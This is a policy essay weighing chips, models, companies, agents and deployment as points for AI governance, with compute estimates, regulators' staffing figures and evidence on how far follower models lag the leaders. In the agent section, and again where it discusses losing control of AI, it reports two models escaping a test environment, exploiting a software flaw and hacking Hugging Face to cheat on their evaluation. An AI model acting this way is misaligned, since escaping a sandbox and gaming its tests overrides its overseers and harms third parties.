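# Where AI Governance Should Focus: Chips, Models, Agents or Deployment

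## From chip to use: the points at which AI can be governed

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, agency practices and company commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Today AI nearly always means machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers design chips, factories make them, data centres run thousands of them together, companies use them to train models, and hospitals, banks and individuals use the models. Governments can intervene at any of these points, but they have too little staff, money and political patience to intervene equally at all of them. People who agree that AI needs governing therefore still disagree about where to do it. The candidates are chips, the people who build AI, models, companies, agents and the settings in which AI is used. A policy's *focus* is the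 point at which it mainly acts.

### Along the chain

The best-known account of AI's ingredients is Ben Buchanan's 2020 paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published by CSET, a security think tank at Georgetown University. It summarises modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The triad is data, algorithms and computing power, or *compute*. To build the language model GPT-3, OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words, filtered them to about 540 gigabytes of text, devised an algorithm with 175 billion adjustable numbers, and ran it for days on high-performance computers. At the time, policymakers talked mostly about data and algorithms, and CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* described compute as the neglected element. Governments now subsidise compute, invest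 in it and restrict its export. The triad leaves out the organisations that combine these ingredients and the people who use the resulting systems, and several proposals for AI governance focus on them.

The chain starts with chips that can do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. Nvidia designs most of them, and AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei design others. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the leading chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Perhaps a dozen firms matter in the chip supply chain, which *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence* calls "extremely concentrated".

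The chips go into data centres, which supply power, cooling and fast connections. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of the large ones, and some AI developers build their own. Sites large enough to train a leading model probably have a few dozen owners worldwide. Far more people and organisations use the chips, because cloud companies rent them by the hour to customers who never possess them.

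Training comes next. A model begins as a huge set of roughly random numbers, called *parameters*. The training program feeds it text in small pieces called *tokens* (a word or part of a word), checks how well it predicts the next one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Thousands of researchers and engineers at the leading companies decide how to do this. The finished model is essentially a file of parameters. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability of its time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten firms that make such models in the United States. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and one or two European ones, perhaps add as many again.

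Most of these firms keep the file private and sell access to it, but some publish it as an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run and modify. Once copies are out, the developer cannot recall them, and an unknown number of actors hold the model instead of one.

The company is a separate point on the chain because it outlasts any one model and because test results for a model don't show how well the company protects its research secrets, how well it watches for sabotage by insiders, or whether it uses a new model internally for months before releasing it to the public.

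An *AI agent* is a model plus software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human supervision. A developer builds the agent and a customer starts it, and one customer can start thousands. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, exploited an unknown flaw in another firm's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The models did this to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

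*Deployment*, the use of AI in a particular setting, is the last point in the chain. It involves millions of actors, including clinics, banks, schools, armies and private individuals. A regulator at this point can see what the AI is for, but a customs officer inspecting a crate of chips can't tell whether they will train a weather model or a hacking tool. This is a problem for policy because actors' purposes are hardest to identify at the points where there are the fewest actors to regulate.

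### How much compute a model takes

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. It is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer. FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip, and the two are easy to mix up. For language models a simple estimate serves:

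C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), includes a version of this count in an appendix. It leaves out the attention operation because this typically takes less than 10% of the total compute.

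Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The multiplier varies by design. In *Hugging Carbon* (2026) it ranges from 5 to 8, which would put this model between 3.0 and 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is close enough for most purposes, but not for a model very near a legal compute threshold.

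The choice of N matters much more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and the formula should include only those active ones. *UberWeb* (2026) lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about one twenty-seventh of the worked example, although it has the same total number of parameters and was trained on more text.

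Reinforcement learning further complicates the calculation of training compute. In this later stage, the model attempts a task and the training program reinforces the attempts that score well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one extra pass through the model to generate each attempt and another to compare it with a reference copy. This brings the total to about ten operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in ordinary training.

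Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware used. The European Commission's guidance accepts estimates based on either chip usage or model architecture, as the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces two of the Commission's examples. In the first, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula. In the second, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies an average of about 490 trillion operations per second from each chip.

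*Inference compute* is the computing power that a finished model uses each time it runs. Running a model involves no backward step, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token. The 400-billion-parameter model would have to process some 45 trillion tokens before running it had used as much compute as training it. Inference compute matters for policy because it affects what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, does reliably better on many tasks when it has longer to "think", as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out. The developer fixes the training compute once, but whoever runs the model partly decides how much inference compute to use, long after any official has looked at the model.

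### Focus, trigger and instrument

Much of the disagreement over where to focus comes from not separating the parts of a rule. Besides its focus, a rule has a *trigger*, the fact that makes it apply to someone, and an *instrument*, the tool it uses, such as a licence, a test before release, an audit or liability for harm.

The EU's AI Act uses compute to trigger a duty that falls on companies. The 400-billion-parameter model above would exceed the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks and supply its compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that ignores this duty can be fined up to 3% of its global turnover. The rule doesn't require anyone to do anything to a chip, so it is a mistake to call it "regulating compute", and objections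 to export controls on chips don't apply to it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use the same separation when they propose *entity-based regulation*. A company's annual spending on AI research or on compute would bring it under the rules. They leave open which duties should follow, but these could include some about particular models. At the other end of the chain, the Act's labelling rules require chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with a machine (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

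| Rule or proposal | Focus | Trigger | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on AI chips | Chips | A chip's performance and destination | Export licence |
| EU rules for the largest general-purpose models | Models | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Notification, risk duties, fines |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | Companies | Yearly spending on AI research or compute | Left open |
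| EU labelling rule for chatbots | Deployment | A system that talks with people | Compulsory disclosure |

### Best for what?

People who argue about the best focus often want different things. Some want to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to make a biological weapon. Others worry about losing control of AI systems that pursue their own goals against the wishes of the people responsible for them; the Hugging Face break-in is a small example of what they fear. Others want to stay ahead of a rival state. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025), for instance, wants to keep frontier AI training in the United States and its closest allies, and to deny China compute that would confer a military advantage. Many voters and legislators care most about everyday harms, such as fraud, fake sexual images, and unfair scores that lead to people being denied loans.

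The best focus for AI governance depends on the goal. A ban on selling advanced chips to China may well help the United States keep its lead. But it would not have prevented the July break-in, in which an American company ran its own models in its own test, and it would not stop someone from making fake images with an open-weight model on a home computer. A labelling rule for chatbots may protect a lonely pensioner from deception, but it does not affect the balance of power with China.

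The goals can also conflict. CNAS wants Washington to promote American compute abroad to keep foreign markets, but each data centre built as a result is another place to monitor for anyone trying to track dangerous training runs. According to ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan, who had worked on AI in the Biden White House, discussed in late 2025 how a lead in compute gives the United States time but does not ensure safety.

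### Too few officials

None of this would matter so much if governments could afford to work at every point on the chain. They plainly can't at present.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls. Its budget for fiscal 2026 is $235 million (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). The enforcement unit accounts for $122 million of that and has 299 positions, with 25 officials stationed overseas. The bureau's head, Kessler, told Congress that these resources were "spread too thin" and asked for 669 positions (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Kessler has an interest in a larger budget, but 25 is a small number of people to follow sensitive goods around the world, and AI chips are only some of those goods.

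The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It has more than 140 staff, including just over 40 in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, though Stan put the unit at 36. The safety and compliance units together employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring them to roughly 110. The policy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

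The US body that tests AI models is much smaller. The administration recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and in early November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. BIS's enforcement unit alone has twelve times the center's budget, but BIS polices exports of every kind, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of where American money goes.

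Numbers like these are a reason to focus on points with few actors. Forty specialists can get to know ten or twenty developers fairly well, but they could not inspect every employer that screens job applicants with AI. The EU leaves most deployed systems to national authorities, and the Commission concedes that enforcement depends on whether member states give those authorities adequate resources.

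### Four tests

However, a governance focus that a small staff can supervise may still miss its goal. Four tests help in judging a focus.

A rule may cover the right company but not the activity that did the damage. The AI Act covers OpenAI, and its fines are large. But according to a New York Times analysis that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether it could be enforced over the July break-in.

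Officials can measure compute well because chips are physical and operations can be counted. But regulators want to know whether a model is dangerous, and compute is only a proxy for that. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the research literature to suggest that models above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold California legislators had proposed, are especially likely to cause catastrophe. A direct measure of danger would be better, but no good one exists.

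Technical change can make training compute thresholds outdated. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding months after o1 came out, and it very probably used less training compute than the thresholds then under discussion. Rules about companies or uses may last longer, but new ways of building or selling AI can make them outdated too.

Export controls and rules on use can also burden people they are not aimed at. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), BIS took an average of 62 days to process export licences in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and American firms have lost sales while they waited. Warren is a political opponent of the administration, though the 2023 average comes from the bureau's own annual report. For rules on use, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the cost of compliance to deter some organisations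 from adopting AI, including some that would have used it harmlessly.

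## What gives a company or a country its lead in AI

Much of the argument about where AI governance should focus depends on where a lead in AI comes from. If it comes from chips, a government that controls chips can protect its own lead or hold back someone else's. If it comes from methods that only the leading companies know, chip controls will have little effect, and secrecy inside a handful of laboratories matters more. A third view is that a country grows strong by using a technology widely, whoever invented it, so guarding chips or secret methods is the wrong focus.

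### Three answers and how to tell them apart

If compute determines who leads in AI, models trained with more compute should generally rank higher. Two developers with equal compute should get similar results, and a developer that loses access to new chips should fall behind.

If proprietary methods (such as better ways of choosing training data) matter more, developers with the same compute should get different results, and the same developers should lead with model after model. Their advantage should shrink when competitors learn the methods.

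The adoption view is about which country gains the most wealth and power from AI, while compute and secret methods are explanations of who has the best model. Model test scores therefore can't show whether the adoption view is right. The evidence for it would be that countries that were quick to use AI grew faster than countries that built better models but used them less. The view could be true whichever explanation of the best model is right.

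### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, set compute and proprietary methods against each other. The three MIT researchers collected 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each they needed its training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a *benchmark* (a standard test for AI models) with multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. They then ran a regression, a statistical method for estimating how far differences in one quantity go along with differences in others:

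ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + company + remainder

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute, calculated with the 6ND formula from the previous section. The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of the score, which accounts for a model near the top of the scale having less room to improve. The period term captures the gains that all developers shared over time. The company term captures whether a developer's models tend to do better than expected from their compute, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to each model.

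The estimate of β was 0.79, which means that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to a model's log-odds. For a model that scores 50%, whose log-odds are zero, this multiplies the odds by about 2.2 and raises the score to about 69%. A second tenfold increase raises it to about 83%, and a third to about 91%. Above 50%, each tenfold increase adds fewer points than the one before.

The same coefficient, 0.79, can be used to convert the other terms into compute. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first year of the data and the last nine months. Dividing that by 0.79 and raising ten to the result gives about 7.5, so the progress all developers shared was worth about as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. By the same conversion, the most efficient developers got as much out of one unit of compute as small developers got out of 61, while DeepSeek's advantage over small developers was only 2.3-fold.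 After Mertens and colleagues removed the effects of company and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency among the major developers still used its compute 41 times as well as one at the 10th.

So there is a secret sauce, but it may not explain who leads, because compute varied far more than efficiency did. The best model in the first year of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a corrected score of 30%. The best in the last nine months was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85% and used roughly 5,000 times as much compute. The middle column of the table breaks down that improvement in log-odds.

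| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model to score 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone accounts for more than all of the improvement in scores among the best models. It accounts for 77% of Llama 2's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. The study's headline figure of 80–90% comes from these shares and applies only to the best models. Across all 809 models, compute explains about a third of the variation in scores, and nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models.

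Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, out of their main analysis because they had no data on the compute used in that work. When they included ten such models, compute mattered less at the frontier, but still more than anything else. When they repeated the analysis on a mathematics benchmark, compute accounted for 73% of the best model's score, the gain from shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the spread between individual models grew to 186-fold.

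The compute figures for secret models are outsiders' estimates, and the one for GPT-4.5 looks high. At about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, it is eight times what Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates for xAI's Grok 4, which came out months later. Llama 2 is also a questionable starting point, because it was the best early model in the data but not in the world. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Even on the high figure for GPT-4.5, compute grew about 190-fold from GPT-4, compared with 5,000-fold from Llama 2. Dropping all the models with doubtful estimates left compute as the main driver of progress at the top, so the ranking of causes is probably right, but the exact percentages are less certain.

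The companies that buy the most chips also tend to hire the most researchers and prepare the most data, so a regression on compute will attribute some of the effect of researchers and data to compute. The 6ND formula for compute also includes the amount of training data. The study's evidence on proprietary methods is weak because its company terms for OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It also included too few models to check whether any company's advantage lasted, so we can't tell whether a secret method gives a lead for six months or ten years.

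A late-2025 study by Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues complicates the split between compute and methods. They tested well-known algorithmic improvements on small models and added results that others had published. Together, these could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Much of the missing gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. If that is right, better methods and more compute are not the separate, additive factors that the regression assumes, because some of the best methods help only those who have the compute to use them.

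### Yesterday's abilities get cheap

The right-hand column of the table supports the opposite conclusion. Mertens and colleagues fixed a modest score of 15% and looked for the smallest model that reached it, rather than following the best model. In January 2023, reaching that score took 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end of the data, Nvidia's Minitron 4B did it with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftyfold reduction. The reduction was nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Company methods and shared progress contributed about equally.

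The fiftyfold figure somewhat overstates Minitron's advantage. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down its own 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller model to imitate the original. By the 6ND formula, 10^21.4 FLOP would train a 15-billion-parameter model on only about 28 billion tokens, which is far too few, so the count must exclude the original model's training. Even so, once someone has trained a large model, giving a small one part of its ability takes very little additional compute.

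Epoch AI's more recent figures suggest that the same thing happens close to the frontier. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and scores 147 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 148. The margins of error overlap, and Epoch calls its Grok estimate speculative. Even so, Kimi K2.5 matched a leading model within seven months, using about one eighty-sixth of the training compute.

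A lead in compute gives a company or country new AI abilities first, but does not stop others from getting them later. A government that wants its own army and companies to have the best model at any given moment still has good reason to care about frontier compute. A government worried that terrorists will get help with a biological weapon has to ask how soon a cheap model will follow the first one that can give such help.

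### How far behind the followers are

Evaluators measure a lag by taking a follower's score and finding the date when a leading model first reached it. Epoch AI does this with its index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), uses its own set of tests, some of them unpublished. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives its results for that model, which comes from a Chinese company.

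| Follower | Measured by | Lag behind the best US or closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models, January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, on 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 177 days |

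A closed model is one whose parameters the developer keeps private. Ergo, an American open-weight model, trails China's Kimi by about three months. But people often treat "open" and "Chinese" as the same thing, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they were made at different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. A month later the lag had grown to 93 days, simply because no better open model had come out. More of the difference comes from the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about level with American models two months older. CAISI, which fixed its set of tests before seeing any results, found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months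 behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can choose which public results to report, and public questions end up in training data. The longer estimates are therefore probably more accurate, at least for tasks that are new to a model.

The same lag in months can also look large or small depending on how performance is scored. *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (Caixin Global, 2026), which summarizes Stanford's AI Index, puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5 stood 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about fourteen times the odds. Yet on several of CAISI's mathematics tests, the two scored within a few percentage points of each other because both got nearly everything right. An index that relies on easy tests like these will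 show near parity even when one model is much stronger on harder tasks.

Cyberattack skills are a useful check because they are among the abilities governments most want to keep scarce. In July 2026, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, could narrow the American lead to weeks. Days later, the British and American government institutes found in a joint test that K3 was far behind American models in these skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 did not achieve full control of a target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which few models could do at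 the time.

Other estimates for cyber skills fall in the same range as those for general ability. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the British institute's finding that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model.

Followers lag less than they would if compute were everything, so something besides their own compute is clearly helping them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) together. By Epoch's estimates, the training compute of leading models rose about 24-fold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, so a tenfold rise took about 20 months. A developer with a tenth of the compute and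 no other help should therefore be about 20 months behind, but the table shows no lag close to that for 2026. This calculation is rough, because a company's yearly spending isn't the same as its largest training run, and if the Grok estimate is too high, the expected lag would be even longer.

Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a longer estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, 6 to 18 months, and calls it remarkable that open developers have held so steady on far smaller budgets. The steadiness of the lag matters more than its exact length, because the followers would presumably have caught up by now if compute were irrelevant.

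### How a lead leaks

Followers benefit partly from knowledge that is open to everyone. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and every leading language model since has built on it. The 7.5-fold shared gain that Mertens and colleagues measured is an estimate of how much this shared knowledge added in about two years. A leader that publishes nothing can still help followers by showing that something is possible. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe for its reasoning model o1, released in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 reached a comparable score 130 days later, by Raschka's count, and DeepSeek published its recipe, so the next follower could start from that. Researchers who change jobs also take methods with them.

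Releasing a model's weights gives away more than publishing a method does, because anyone who downloads the model gets the result of the training compute without paying for it. Many models can then be built from a few. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the 809-model dataset, 770 of the entries come from 211 base models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. It argues that this openness helps Chinese laboratories stay near the frontier despite their shortage of compute, because wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Companies in other countries benefit too, since an American start-up can build on Qwen as easily as a Chinese one can.

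*Distillation* is a way to copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights. The follower sends many questions to the leader's model, collects the answers and any reasoning steps shown, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves the follower much of the expensive trial and error by which the leader's model learned to solve the problems. Distillation works well when the model's owner does it, as with Minitron.

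Rivals may also train their models on the outputs of a leading company's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the three companies' models improved. The practice is hard to stop, probably because it involves relatively little text and the traffic looks much like that of ordinary customers. Even at 5,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges come to 80 billion tokens, around half a percent of the text used to train a large model.

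Distillation should also leave gaps, because a student model can copy only what the teacher model outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's poor results at writing exploits. The public versions of American models have safeguards that block such requests, so there would be few good answers to learn from. This is still a guess, since a shortage of compute or less interest in hacking on the part of K3's developer would produce the same pattern.

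These leaks need different remedies, and chip controls address none of them directly. A developer can stop publishing its methods and weights. It can guard against distillation by monitoring its customers more closely, hiding its models' reasoning steps, or keeping a model from the public altogether, though that last option means giving up the revenue the model would bring in.

### Invention and spread

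Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that governments worry too much about who invents a technology. Ding focuses on *general-purpose technologies*, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which are useful in nearly every industry. Most of the gain from such a technology comes in the industries that adopt it, not the one that invents it. Adoption often takes decades, because firms have to reorganise and large numbers of ordinary engineers have to learn the new skills. Over that time, faster adoption matters much more than a few years' head start in invention.

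Ding's historical cases are the industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and mechanical engineering through American industry. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and much of the chip business, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding's explanation is that computers spread more widely through the American economy. Three or four cases, each with rival explanations, can't prove a law, but they make it hard to assume that the country that invents a technology will gain the economic lead.

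In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the think tank RAND, Jackson (2026) says Ding describes AI competition as a sprint to an advanced system followed by a marathon of putting it to use. Jackson adds that accidents and misuse will slow the marathon runners. The lead depends on the benefit left after this damage, so a country that loses the sprint could still pull ahead if it manages the damage better.

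Microsoft estimated from its own usage data that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used AI tools at the end of 2025. The United States makes most of the best models but came 24th, with 28%, so a country can lead in invention without leading in use. However, these figures count anyone who uses an AI tool at all, even just to ask a chatbot for a recipe. Use inside firms is closer to the kind of adoption that moved economies in Ding's cases. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of companies already working with AI said they made at least moderate use of agents.

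Caixin Global reports that the AI Index puts the United States ahead of China in leading models and private investment, and China ahead in research publications and robots. Luong documents that China's cheap open models are spreading quickly abroad. Ding has argued, however, that China is weaker at spreading technology through its own economy than at inventing it. A count of models derived from Qwen can't test that claim, because it measures interest among software developers worldwide. A test would need to compare productivity across industries over many years, and it is too early for that.

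A serious reply to Ding is that an AI system that can do AI research, unlike electricity, helps to make its successor. It can do so inside the company that built it, without waiting for hospitals and factories to reorganise. Rapid innovation might then continue even as adoption spreads, and the leader might reach abilities so far beyond everyone else's that a slower rate of adoption would hardly matter. Ding's cases contain no example of this, so they neither support nor weaken the reply.

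### Would a lead of months become decisive?

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology policy, treats this as the question behind the dispute over chip controls. It is about *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. This ranges from the help with coding that laboratories have used for years to models that build their successors with no human involvement, which Rhodium thinks isn't yet possible but may be near. Anthropic and many advocates of a hard line on China argue that the United States has only a short time to use its lead in compute, and that American companies can slow down safely only if China does too. Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia, and others regard self-improvement as one more step in normal development, and think tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner. Both sides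 have money at stake, because controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and reduce Nvidia's sales.

A lag of months might come to matter more if AI progress speeds up, because the same lag would then mean a larger gap in capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time, and puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month for both, the same 4.4-month lag would mean closed models could handle tasks about 21 times as long.

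A 4.4-month lead would be decisive only if the leader used those months to gain something the follower could not undo, such as military superiority or control of the chip supply. If progress hit a ceiling, the follower would reach it 4.4 months later and the advantage would disappear. The follower might also have fewer chips than the leader when it automates research. The number of AI researchers a country can run at once depends on its inference compute, and Rhodium Group projects that the United States could have three to seventeen times as much total compute as China in 2030. A lead in chips could therefore lengthen the lag, which is largely why people who expect rapid self-improvement care so much about chips.

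Sceptics reply that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need compute. The results of Mertens and colleagues give them some support. At the frontier, better methods added about 1.0 to the log-odds and compute added 2.9, so new ideas without new chips would have had a modest effect at the old pace of research. But automation would change that pace. To match a 5,000-fold growth in compute, shared progress would have had to run about four times as fast as it did. Measured from GPT-4, where compute grew about 190-fold, it would have had to run between two and three times as fast. A very large number of automated researchers might plausibly achieve that speed-up. It would be harder if the benefits of the best new methods, like the transformer, appear only in large training runs, because the researchers would then spend much of their time waiting for chips.

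A company that expected its lead to compound would have good reason to stop publishing its research and to keep its best model internal, where competitors couldn't distil it. Competitors could still learn from theft and departing staff, but they would lose most of the channels that have kept them within a few months of the leader.

If leads were already compounding, the lags should be getting longer, but the figures show no clear widening. Epoch AI put the lag for open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. Raschka's December figures are three months for the best Chinese model and six for the best American one. These measures cover only models that the public can use, though, and Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A lead growing inside a company would not show up until the company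 released the model.

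## The case for governing chips, and the tools it offers

In 2026 the followers stayed within months of the leaders on far less compute, but the leaders still used enormous amounts of it, and the case for governing chips rests on that fact. The fullest statement of the case is *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence*, which Girish Sastry and 18 co-authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities published in February 2024. Their first premise is that frontier AI needs large amounts of compute, and they add that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. If all this is true, a government that can track and restrict chips can track and restrict the development of the most capable AI. They conclude only that this is feasible, and they differ a good deal among themselves over which uses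 of the power would be desirable.

### Why chips and not data or algorithms

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) is a shorter version of the argument, written for Lawfare by three of the same authors. It supports the first premise with the growth of training compute for leading systems, which rose by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling roughly every six months. Researchers have also found that in many areas of AI, performance on the training task improves predictably as compute grows, so developers have had a reason to keep buying more.

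Compute on this scale is hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If each H100 chip averaged 490 trillion operations per second, as in the European Commission's example, a developer would need about 118,000 of them to finish in 100 days. Each chip is rated at 700 watts, so together they would draw more than 80 megawatts before cooling. Power companies and neighbours notice a site like that. By contrast, the filtered text behind GPT-3 fits on a portable drive and a new algorithm may fit on a few pages, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company has either.

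Compute is *excludable* because a chip can be in only one place, so a supplier can withhold it from a buyer by refusing to ship it. Datasets and algorithms can be copied without taking anything from their owner, so keeping them from a rival works only until the first leak. But a company that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them, so excluding it from compute means controlling cloud companies as well as shipments.

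Officials can count chips and look up how many operations per second each design performs and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Data and algorithms have no comparable measure. A gigabyte of spam is the same size as a gigabyte of physics textbooks, and an algorithm's length doesn't show how good it is. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of the field, found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

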